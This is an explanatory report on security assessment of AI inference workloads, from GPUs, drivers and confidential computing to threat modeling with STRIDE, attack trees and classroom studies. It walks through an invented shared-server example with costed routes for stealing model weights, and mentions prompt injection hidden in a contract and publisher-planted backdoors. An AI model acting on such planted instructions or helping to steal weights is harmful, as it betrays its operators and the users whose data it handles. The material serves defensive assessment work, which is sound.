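# Security assessment of AI workloads, from chips and drivers to cloud and model code

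## The parts of an AI workload and what an assessment tries to protect

An AI workload is a computing job that trains a machine-learning model or runs a trained one to answer requests (inference). For large models, both kinds of job run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and many organisations rent them in a cloud company's data centre. A user's question reaches the GPU through a stack of cloud services, operating systems, model code, drivers and firmware (software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system). Different companies build and run these layers, and a weakness in one layer can expose the model or its users' data. In a security assessment, specialists look for such weaknesses and report them to the engineers who can fix them.

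Assessors describe a system in terms of assets and trust boundaries. An asset is something worth protecting, such as a model or a user's messages. A trust boundary is a point in the system where data or commands pass between parties that do not fully trust each other.

Inference usually involves three such parties, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The model owner holds the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider supplies the machines. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow at this scale, so the weights, prompts and answers must be unencrypted somewhere on the service provider's hardware.

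### A prompt's path to the GPU and back

A prompt starts on a device that the user or the user's employer controls. The application encrypts it and sends it over the internet to a gateway or load balancer run by the service operator. This is the first trust boundary. Usually, the gateway decrypts the prompt, and the operator's software handles readable text from there on. Alternatively, the application can encrypt the prompt so that only a protected area on the inference machine can decrypt it. *Security Model*, the documentation for a hosted service from the AI developer Cohere, describes such a design, in which the load balancer carries only ciphertext.

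The orchestration layer, commonly Kubernetes, sits behind the gateway and decides which machine runs each program. The service operator or the cloud company controls it. The traffic crossing this boundary is mostly commands, and whoever controls orchestration can start, stop or replace the software that will read the prompt.

The chosen machine often runs workloads from several customers, called tenants. Software called a hypervisor separates them by running several virtual machines on the computer and controlling what each can reach. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, so this layer has two boundaries, one between tenants and one between each tenant and the cloud company. The second is weak without special protection because the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", as Cohere puts it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, starts from the same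 problem.

The model software usually runs in a container, either inside the virtual machine or directly on the host. A container packages a program with its libraries but uses the operating system underneath. Before a container can use a GPU, the host needs a working driver, the privileged software through which the operating system controls the GPU. Sarus' *NVIDIA Container Runtime hook* specifies this requirement for one container engine. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, after the container is created but before it starts, a small program called a hook reads the container's configuration file and injects the chosen GPU devices. The host's operator controls the hook, but the tenant may have written part of the configuration, so the hook may process tenant-supplied data on the host.

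The container holds the serving framework, the software that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. The service operator configures the framework, which must keep outsiders from controlling it and keep one user's data from reaching another user. According to vLLM's *Security* documentation, vLLM, a widely used open-source framework, relies on the surrounding network for much of this protection. An API key protects only some of the server's functions. Others, including one that runs inference and one that replaces the model's weights, need no key, and the documentation advises operators to put a filtering proxy in front of the server.

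The data goes from the framework to the driver and then over PCIe, which connects the main processor to devices such as GPUs. The GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to fetch data from main memory without the processor's involvement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studied this transfer on NVIDIA's H100 and treated PCIe as untrusted, since someone in control of the host could watch or alter the traffic. Small processors inside the GPU run NVIDIA's firmware. One manages start-up and resources, and another, in confidential mode, decrypts and checks incoming data. Most of that firmware is closed, so customers depend on NVIDIA code they cannot read.

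The prompt is plaintext in GPU memory because the GPU has to calculate on it. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into prefill, when the GPU processes the whole prompt in parallel, and decoding, when it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To avoid repeating work, the GPU keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which can take up tens of gigabytes for a long session. Data derived from the prompt therefore stays in GPU memory after prefill, and a provider that shares caches between tenants to save memory risks leaking one tenant's prompts to another.

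Each new token returns by the same route. Even when encryption covers the whole way back, an observer can still see the timing and size of the messages. Cohere lists this among the risks that its design does not remove.

### The weights' path from storage to the GPU

Weights are usually stored encrypted in the cloud, and a separate key management service holds the key. In an ordinary deployment, the serving machine obtains the key, decrypts the weights into main memory and copies them over PCIe to the GPU, so the cloud company could read them along the way. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service releases the key only to a protected area that has proved which software it is running. That area decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU.

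The weak point is now the key service's policy, because reading the weights depends on having permission there rather than on knowing the key. An attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account could edit that policy and decrypt the weights without accessing a GPU. Running a key service on the model owner's own machine avoids this attack, but the owner must then build the service securely and connect it over an outside network.

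Weights also exist outside the inference service. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an API, and on-premises deployment by another organisation. An attacker could steal the weights from an unencrypted training backup even if the inference service is well protected.

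Weights can also endanger the server, because some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is opened. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were discovered in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public model repository, and that others were still turning up a year later. An operator who downloads a model therefore has a trust boundary at the storage bucket.

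### Parts away from the main path

A diagram of the request path leaves out some components that have a great deal of control over that path. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that data centre staff use to manage the server remotely. Another is the boot firmware, which runs before the operating system and loads it, so malicious code placed there can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The hardware supplier writes the boot firmware and the BMC's software, and the data centre operator updates them. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a GPU's configuration through the BMC, rewrite its boot firmware, or detach a GPU and give it to another virtual machine.

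A model too large for one GPU constantly sends intermediate results over the links between GPUs, while a request to a small model doesn't use them. The data centre operator controls the cabling, and protection for these links is recent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left them out of scope in 2025. The H100 machine that Gu and colleagues tested could not use confidential mode across several GPUs, but newer hardware can. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes encrypted links among up to eight Blackwell GPUs, and VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts them across a rack of 72. By default, vLLM sends traffic between separate servers unprotected and relies on an isolated network.

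The build pipeline turns source code into the software that the servers run. Its owner may be the model owner, the service provider or an outside project, and code crosses a boundary each time a developer adds someone else's package. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 in which someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the name of a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The standard installer installed the public copy instead of PyTorch's own, and the malicious package sent users' files and system details to the attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", since an attacker there can plant code in the program that decrypts weights and prompts. Their preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and compare the results.

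### Assets and attackers

Model owners worry most about the weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. Prompts and answers matter most to users. Keys and login credentials have little value in themselves but give an attacker access to everything else. The integrity of outputs is easier to overlook. An attacker who alters the weights or the software can make a model less accurate, or wrong in chosen cases, without stealing anything. Of all these assets, computing time has the largest everyday market. *A Survey of Cloud-Based GPU Threats*, by Huq, Lin and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, names cryptocurrency mining as by far the most common motive for hijacking cloud GPUs.

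The techniques and design knowledge behind better models are a valuable asset that lies largely outside the stack, in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) rated human routes to this knowledge, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Testing a driver or a hypervisor would not reveal these routes.

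Attackers differ mainly in the access they start with. An outside user can reach only the public interface. A co-tenant runs code on the same hardware as the victim. A cloud insider may control the host, the hypervisor and the BMC. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can tamper with firmware, packages or model files before they arrive. A state can combine all of these, and has the money and patience to do it.

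A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND ranks attackers in five levels of operational capacity, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. Its experts largely agreed about what the weaker groups could do but disagreed much more about the strongest. They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, yet RAND's second security level, meant to stop most professional opportunists, leaves insiders out of its threat model.

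### Basic protections and their assumptions

Process isolation is the oldest of the common protections. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, gives each running program its own memory and uses the processor to block access to the rest. Isolation depends on the kernel and every driver loaded into it having no flaw that a program could exploit.

Container isolation builds on this by limiting which files, devices and network connections a group of processes can see. All containers on a machine still share one kernel. The isolation depends on this kernel and on the software that sets up the containers. A flaw in either may allow a container escape, in which code inside a container gains control of the host.

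Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which leaves a much smaller attack surface between tenants. This isolation depends on the hypervisor having no exploitable flaw and on the people who run it being honest.

Devices need separate treatment because direct memory access bypasses the processor's usual memory checks. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU may read or write. Its protection depends on the operating system or hypervisor setting those limits correctly.

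Memory with error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that it uses to repair or detect a small number of wrong bits. Engineers designed ECC for accidental errors, which they assumed would be few and scattered. Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of a memory chip, makes that assumption less reliable.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Its most common form in the cloud is the confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the hypervisor from reading it. A TEE's protection depends on the chip and its firmware being sound and on nobody probing the silicon. It does not protect availability, since the operator can switch the machine off. The slowdown is now modest. In NVIDIA's own benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter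 model, throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent.

Attestation lets a remote party check which software a TEE is running through a report signed by the hardware. The report contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the loaded software. The check is reliable only if the signing key has stayed secret and the checker knows which measurements to expect. A correct measurement shows that the expected program is running, but the program may still have bugs. Cohere similarly acknowledges that attestation can identify some of the low-level firmware it depends on as genuine, but that outsiders cannot inspect that firmware.

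### Kinds of assessment

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, from whom, where it can be attacked, and what is assumed to be safe. A vulnerability assessment searches a real system broadly for weaknesses, such as outdated software or bad settings, usually without exploiting them. Penetration testers exploit weaknesses, with permission and within an agreed scope, to find out how far an attacker would get. Auditors compare a system with stated claims or requirements, often with access to source code and internal documents. A red team imitates a particular attacker with a particular goal, such as copying the weights, and may attack through people and buildings as well as software. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. Companies use these names loosely, so the agreed scope of a piece of work is a better guide to what it involves than its name.

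"Red teaming" causes extra confusion in AI, where it often means testing a model's behaviour by trying to make it produce forbidden or harmful answers. Smith and Ingram distinguish this from the cyber assessment of the AI component and observe that most red-teaming frameworks for AI focus on the model. They also argue that an ordinary intrusion is often a more practical way to corrupt a model's output than a mathematically crafted input. This argument holds only for an attacker who already has access to the system, and a security assessment has to establish whether an attacker can get that access.

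The two kinds of testing can overlap. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container with no network isolation by default. A hostile prompt could lead the model to write code that attacks internal services. A behaviour tester would check whether the model writes such code, and a security assessor would check what the code could reach when it runs.

Evidence about the security of AI workloads comes from several kinds of work, each suited to a different question.

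| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | Where does the design let an attacker cross a trust boundary? |
| Studies of practitioners | How do security teams look for threats, and which do they miss? |
| Audits | Does a particular system meet its stated security claims? |
| Laboratory attacks | Does an attack work on real hardware under known conditions? |
| Reverse engineering | What does a closed component actually do? |
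| Vulnerability research | Does software in wide use contain an exploitable flaw? |
| Observation of deployed systems | Which weaknesses are present in the field, and which do attackers use? |

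## Building a threat model on paper

A team can write a threat model before the system exists, because the work requires only a description of the design and people who understand it. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) calls the finished document "the primary engineering record of the security analysis" of a design and argues that companies should publish theirs. One of its examples is Meta's threat model for the system that runs AI features in WhatsApp.

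Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, then at Microsoft, began to develop in 2006. They ask what the team is working on, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond and whether it did the job well. The team answers them in order with a diagram and a list of assumptions, a list of threats, a decision about each threat, and a record of checks.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of the questions. "Working on" keeps a team focused on the part of the system it can still change easily, while "building" would lead it to reconsider the whole system. "What can go wrong?" lets people take part without knowing what security specialists mean by a threat. The third question, "What are we going to do about it?", is broader than "How do we fix it?" because a team may also remove the risky feature,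 accept the risk or transfer it to someone else.

### An invented example

Suppose a small company, the operator, takes an openly available language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to review contracts. The operator rents a whole server with one GPU from a cloud company and serves the model to two rival law firms, Ash and Birch.

Each firm runs its own scanning code in a separate container. The code uses the GPU to turn images of contracts into text. A third container holds the serving framework and the fine-tuned weights. All three containers share one kernel, one driver and one GPU, with no hypervisor between the firms.

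Each firm wants to keep its contracts secret from the other. The operator wants to keep the model weights secret, and everyone needs the reviews to be correct.

### Drawing the system

Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) describes Microsoft's version. A rectangle stands for a person or system outside the team's control, a circle for running code, an arrow for moving data and a pair of parallel lines for stored data. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. Shostack reports in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that the diagrams usually have 10 to 150 elements. Microsoft chose this kind of diagram because it is easy to understand and many attacks on software follow the flow of data.

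Hernan and colleagues give rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram. One is that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. The operator's first sketch shows a request log that nobody reads, but support staff read it when a customer complains. These staff can therefore see both firms' contracts and belong on the diagram.

Data also needs a process to move it. An arrow straight from cloud storage to the GPU would leave out the step where the serving framework holds the decrypted weights in main memory.

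A team may merge similar elements only if they are inside the same trust boundary. The two scanners use the same technology, but merging them would erase the boundary between Ash and Birch, which the firms care about most.

The firms' own computers appear in the threat model only as external parties. An attacker at Birch doesn't have to use the operator's app, so the model can't be based on what the app allows.

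### Applying STRIDE to each element

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft engineers use to answer the second question:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be someone else.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** doing something and then plausibly denying it.
- **Information disclosure:** revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it.
- **Denial of service:** making the system unavailable.
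- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights that the attacker shouldn't have.

Not every threat applies to every shape on the diagram. Hernan and colleagues match threats to types of shape, which gives the following for the law firms' server.

| Type of element | In the example | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| External party | Ash's staff, Birch's staff, the operator's staff, the cloud company's staff | Spoofing, repudiation |
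| Process | Gateway, Ash's scanner, Birch's scanner, serving framework, host system (kernel and driver), key service, BMC | All six |
| Data store | Encrypted weights, GPU memory, request log | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation for the log |
| Data flow | Text from a scanner to the framework, weights from the framework to the GPU, and so on | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

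The team then works through the combinations, such as those for the serving framework. A false copy of the framework could collect the scanners' text (spoofing). Birch could alter the weights so that Ash's reviews miss certain clauses (tampering), or use hours of GPU time and deny it (repudiation). The framework could return part of Ash's contract to Birch (information disclosure). An enormous document from Birch could delay Ash's work (denial of service). A crafted request could let Birch run commands inside the framework's container (elevation of privilege).

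Even this small system gives 60 combinations, not counting data flows: 8 for the external parties, 42 for the processes and 10 for the stores. Many won't matter. In *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a Microsoft engineer counted at least 18 threats for a tiny diagram and said that most or many of them weren't meaningful. The main work is going through the list and writing down why each threat matters or doesn't.

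Microsoft adopted this routine because brainstorming left doubts about completeness and repeatability, even among experts. The matching of threats to elements came from an analysis of past vulnerabilities and suits the kinds of flaw that Microsoft issues updates for. Shostack did not claim it was universal, and suggested that other organisations might extend or replace it.

A team also has to decide how much effort to spend on data that never crosses a boundary. Hernan and colleagues would focus on the exposed flows but still check that the boundary is where the diagram shows it. If an outside logging company holds the operator's request log, for example, the contracts leave the server every day.

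### Following one kind of data

Going through a diagram element by element can't reveal a copy of the data that is missing from the diagram. SP 800-154, a draft guide to "data-centric system threat modeling" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016), starts from the data instead and treats threat modeling as a form of risk assessment for selected data.

The team chooses the data and records every place where the system may store, send or process it. The team then selects the attacks to consider at each place, describes the protections against them, and analyses the result to decide which protections to change. The output is a table of locations, attacks and protections.

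The fine-tuned weights are in several locations, including the storage bucket, main memory and GPU memory. They are also on the machine where the operator fine-tuned them and in that machine's backups, but the server's diagram doesn't show the machine or its backups.

The 2016 draft of the guide is still the current version, although NIST said in January 2025 that it planned to finish it. *Genomic Data Threat Modeling* is a later and fuller NIST example that officially follows the four questions. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack called it "big and maybe intimidating", with about 50 pages of content and 13 authors, and asked whether a simpler model could serve some of the same purposes.

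### Writing down the assumptions

Both methods depend on the team's assumptions. The operator assumes that the cloud company's staff are honest, that the driver has no flaw that a scanner could exploit, that the GPU's memory has error correction switched on, and that outsiders can reach the framework only through the gateway. The team should name an owner for each assumption and state what evidence would show it to be false. The operator is responsible for the gateway assumption, since vLLM's developers expect whoever runs the software to protect it with a proxy.

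Hernan and colleagues observe that combining subsystems frequently breaks their designers' assumptions, such as that nobody would connect a program to the internet. Ash's developers may have written their scanner to run on its own machine. On the shared server, it may leave text in GPU memory where the next program can read it. Kohnfelder and Shostack similarly note that a component on a private network faces very different inputs from the same component on the public internet.

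### Choosing the opponent

Assumptions about attackers need the same treatment, because a team that plans for every possible attacker will never finish. RAND defines five levels of attacker that a team can use for this, each with a matching security level for systems that would probably stop that attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
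| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

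Level 3 seems right for the law firms' server. A competitor might hire professionals, and an unhappy employee of the operator already has access. A state has little reason to steal the weights of a contract reviewer, but it might well want the contracts if Ash's clients include an arms manufacturer. The operator may therefore need to assume a stronger attacker for the prompts than for the weights. RAND designed its levels for weights, so a team that uses them for other assets has to make that adjustment itself.

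### Catalogues of known attacks

STRIDE's categories are broad, so a team still has to think of the actual attacks, and catalogues of attacks help with this. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for systems that use AI. Both sort attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access) and techniques (how the attacker gets it).

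ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS (2021) listed 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 and 46 for September 2025. The training organisation EC-Council more recently counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases updates monthly and that much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents (AI systems that take actions with little supervision). A threat model should therefore record which version of ATLAS it uses.

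Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means attackers have used it. The operator can use the grades to decide what to examine first, although attackers may later use a technique that is only feasible today.

ATLAS includes attacks on the law firms' system that an ordinary server team might miss. A contract could contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The base model could contain a backdoor from its publisher. ATLAS is less helpful for the shared GPU. A copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, places GPU hardware under supply-chain compromise. That covers a card that someone tampered with before delivery, but the law firms also have to worry about a hostile tenant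 sharing a genuine card.

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO, a threat modeling framework for systems of AI agents. It divides such a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The team lists threats in each layer and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. The second step would help the operator, since an instruction hidden in a contract might lead to an attack on the host. But containers, drivers and firmware all fall within the deployment and infrastructure layer, so MAESTRO is too coarse for most of the server.

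*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's newest contribution, is a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft has a new index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, objects that such lists are static and that ATLAS largely omits failures without an attacker, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes. Huwyler proposes nine broad domains instead and fits all 133 recent incidents from a public database into them. Misuse accounted for 61 per cent, unreliable outputs for 27 per cent and the supply chain for 5 per cent. Full coverage is not very impressive with categories this wide. The percentages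 also reflect only what people report publicly, and a company would be unlikely to notice a silent theft from GPU memory, let alone publicise it. The objection is fair for a company estimating all its losses from AI, but it matters less to someone assessing a server's defences against attack.

### One threat for each layer

The operator can use the diagram, the six STRIDE categories and the catalogues to fill in a table like the one below. The last column serves as a test plan. The operator would run the riskier tests on a separate machine of the same type.

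| Layer | Threat | Assumption that it breaks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Someone at Birch reaches a framework function that needs no key and replaces the weights | The gateway blocks every function that the firms don't need | Call each function from an outside test account |
| Model | Hidden text in a contract makes the model leave a clause out of its review | The model treats a contract only as material to review | Review contracts with and without planted instructions |
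| Serving framework | Birch's answers come faster when Ash has sent the same text, because the firms share a key-value cache | One firm's timing doesn't depend on the other's prompts | Compare response times for repeated and new text from two test accounts |
| Container | A flaw in the container software lets Birch's scanner take over the host | Tenant code and settings can't affect the host | Check versions against known flaws and attempt an escape |
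| Driver | A malformed command from a scanner corrupts kernel memory | The driver checks every command | Send the driver large numbers of malformed commands |
| GPU memory | Birch's scanner changes bits in the weights through Rowhammer | Error correction is on and repairs the changes | Read the setting, attempt bit changes and compare the weights with a clean copy |
| Main memory | Birch misuses the GPU's direct memory access to read Ash's data | The IOMMU restricts the GPU to permitted addresses | Inspect the IOMMU's settings and request a forbidden address |
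| BMC and boot firmware | An intruder on the management network installs altered firmware | Only authorised staff can reach that network | Try to reach it from a scanner and compare firmware hashes |
| Storage and keys | A stolen administrator account downloads and decrypts the weights | No single account can do both | Review permissions and try with a test account |
| Build pipeline | A replaced package copies data out of the framework | Every package is the one its publisher released | Build the software in two places and compare the results |

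### Ranking the threats with an attack tree

The table treats the ten threats separately, but an attacker needs only one working route, which may require several steps. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) proposed comparing routes with a tree that has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it below. At an OR node, any one branch is enough, so the node's cost is that of its cheapest branch. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch, so the node's cost is the sum of its branches' costs.

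Here is a tree for stealing the fine-tuned weights. All the costs are invented.

```
Copy the fine-tuned weights (OR)                     $20,000
|
+-- Through Birch's scanner (AND)                    $20,000
|   +-- Take over a Birch developer's login           $5,000
|   +-- Get from the container to the host (OR)      $15,000
|       +-- Known flaw in old container software     $15,000
|       +-- New flaw in the GPU driver               $60,000
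|
+-- Through the administrator's account (AND)        $35,000
|   +-- Get use of the account (OR)                  $30,000
|   |   +-- Trick the administrator into logging in  $30,000
|   |   +-- Bribe the administrator                  $80,000
|   +-- Download the weights unnoticed                $5,000
|
+-- Through the build pipeline (AND)                 $60,000
|   +-- Plant code in a package                      $50,000
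|   +-- Get the weights past the network rules       $10,000
|
+-- Through the BMC (AND)                            $70,000
    +-- Reach the management network                 $25,000
    +-- Install altered boot firmware                $45,000
```

The cheapest route goes through the container software and costs $5,000 + $15,000 = $20,000. Suppose the operator installs the missing update, and finding a new flaw in the updated software would cost $90,000. The driver is now the cheapest option in this branch, so the branch's cost rises to $5,000 + $60,000 = $65,000. The cost of the whole goal rises only to $35,000, because the administrator's account is now the cheapest way in.

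The operator then gives the administrator a hardware login key, which raises the cost of tricking them to $150,000. Bribery still costs $80,000, so this branch now costs $85,000, and the build pipeline becomes the cheapest route.

| Route | At first | After the container update | After the login key as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's scanner | **$20,000** | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Administrator's account | $35,000 | **$35,000** | $85,000 |
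| Build pipeline | $60,000 | $60,000 | **$60,000** |
| BMC | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

After the container update, further work on containers would not have made the weights any safer from the easiest attack. Specialists easily miss this because each sees only one layer. Schneier found the same problem in email encryption, where people argued about key length although an attacker could more easily record what the victim typed.

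The tree also depends on the attacker. If the weights are worth $50,000 to a thief, the two fixes have made theft unprofitable. A level-2 attacker with $10,000 could not have afforded even the original route. A level-3 group with $1 million could afford all four routes and might go ahead for a reason other than profit. Stealing Ash's contracts would need a separate tree, with a branch for the support staff who read the log.

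The final ranking is uncertain, since the scanner would again be the cheapest route if the driver flaw cost 10 per cent less than estimated. Shostack criticised DREAD, an older scheme for scoring threats, for using numbers without defining their scales and making a judgement look like a calculation. Invented or guessed costs can mislead in the same way. They are more reliable for finding a large gap, such as the one between $20,000 and $60,000, than for ranking $60,000, $65,000 and $70,000.

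### Decisions and checks

The third question requires a decision for every threat. Shostack lists Microsoft's options in order of preference: redesign, apply a standard protection, apply a custom protection (with caution), or accept the risk under a policy. The operator could redesign by giving each firm its own server, which would remove the threats between neighbours at the container, driver and GPU but roughly double the hardware bill. Deleting contract text from the log costs almost nothing. The operator might accept the risk from the BMC, which it doesn't control, and ask the cloud company for evidence about it.

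To answer the fourth question, the team checks that the diagram matches the finished system, that it has considered every STRIDE threat for every element, and that it has made a decision about each threat. Later test results are better evidence. If penetration testers keep finding problems that were missing from the threat model, the team should change how it builds its threat models.

### Does AI infrastructure need its own methods?

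People in the field disagree about how much of a threat model should be specific to AI. Cunningham and Dotter call traditional security models essential but say that they "do not fully capture the unique attack paths introduced by AI". The best evidence for that view is an attack in which someone with a valid account sends a model many questions, collects the answers and uses them to train a cheaper imitation. Every request is authorised and no software fails, so a team that looks only for unauthorised access will miss the attack.

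*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) also reports gaps in the AI-specific lists. It collects 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. Some, such as stealing commercial models through their public interfaces, were missing from the ATLAS data it used. A language model extracted much of the material from the papers, so the total is less reliable than the individual cases.

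The same study supports the other side. Foundjem and colleagues examined 854 machine-learning code repositories, where the most frequent weaknesses were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows (writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it). Security engineers knew about all of these long before large language models. Shostack's four questions don't depend on any technology, and in his 2008 paper he expected users of STRIDE to change its list of threats. ATLAS itself took 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK in 2021.

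The general catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, also added AI-focused techniques to its main matrix for company systems in version 20, released on 13 October 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). They include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to a Japanese report by 三村 (2026).

Five of the ten threats in the law firms' table (gateway, container, BMC, storage and build pipeline) would look much the same if the server ran payroll software. The three that involve the driver, GPU memory and main memory could arise wherever strangers share a GPU, for instance to render films. Only the shared cache and the hidden instruction depend on a language model. The operator can therefore keep the ordinary procedure but needs better threat lists for the GPU and the model. A team that used only a general cloud checklist would probably miss half the table, and one that used only an AI checklist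 might forget to update the container software.

### What a paper model cannot establish

The claim that Birch's scanner could change bits in the weights is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on that type of card. The threat model gives a reason to run the test and an idea of what success would mean for Ash. Protections also need to be checked on the real system, because a document may list error correction as on when it is off. A diagram goes out of date as soon as an engineer adds a connection without drawing it.

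The team also can't show that its list is complete. Hernan and colleagues concede that protecting every component doesn't prove that the whole system is secure, because new threats can appear when the components interact. To catch forgotten attacks, Schneier suggests passing the attack tree to another person and repeating the process, possibly over several months. This helps, but it has no clear stopping point. But Shostack warns against studying ever larger systems, because analysts can then act on less and less of what they find.

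In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The practical advice for the operator is to revisit the threat model when the driver changes, a third firm joins or a new attack appears in the catalogues.

It is also hard to tell a good threat model from a poor one by reading it. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure quality. Two teams can follow the same steps and produce different lists. Researchers have had to observe and test practitioners to find out how well these methods work when practitioners use them.

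## Surveys and experiments on how teams model threats

Most threat modeling experiments give several teams the same system description and compare their lists of threats with a reference list. Precision is the share of a team's listed threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference threats that the team found. If the reference list has 50 threats and a team lists 20, 15 of them correct, the team's precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.30.

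### STRIDE in the classroom

The early reference study, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), covers 41 master's students in ten teams who applied STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system over two years. They had lectures, about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of typical threats. The average team spent 25 person-hours, listed 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Precision was 0.81 and recall 0.36. The students found 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding the time spent writing up the results.

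Results varied widely between teams. One found 8 correct threats, while another found 53 and missed only 2, but also listed 15 wrong ones. Teams that worked longer didn't find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Denial of service had the most missed threats, almost three for each one found. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version with login and access controls and drew much larger diagrams. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31.

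These recall figures depend on how the researchers scored the lists. Two experts (only one in the third year) decided which catalogue entries applied to the system, and a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry. The study therefore measured how thoroughly students worked through a known list. Students got no credit for threats outside the catalogue, and a general software catalogue would probably have no entry for a tenant who changes bits in another tenant's GPU memory.

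There was also some evidence that STRIDE helps. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Before, every team neglected authentication, although the assignment explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they required hard-to-guess credentials, secure channels for sending them and sessions that expire. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the system for longer.

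Later experiments compared the element-by-element version of STRIDE with one that goes through each interaction between two elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment that had 110 students, this time with 45 students who worked mostly in pairs on a home-monitoring system.

| Experiment | STRIDE variant | Correct threats per team | Wrong threats per team | Mean precision |
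|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 110 students | By element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.62 |
| Original, 110 students | By interaction | 11.6 | 15 | 0.58 |
| Replication, 45 students | By element | 5.33 | 11.25 | 0.40 |
| Replication, 45 students | By interaction | 5.90 | 9.50 | 0.43 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants in precision or in correct threats per hour. The replication used smaller teams and allowed about two hours instead of four, which may explain the shorter lists. It didn't measure recall.

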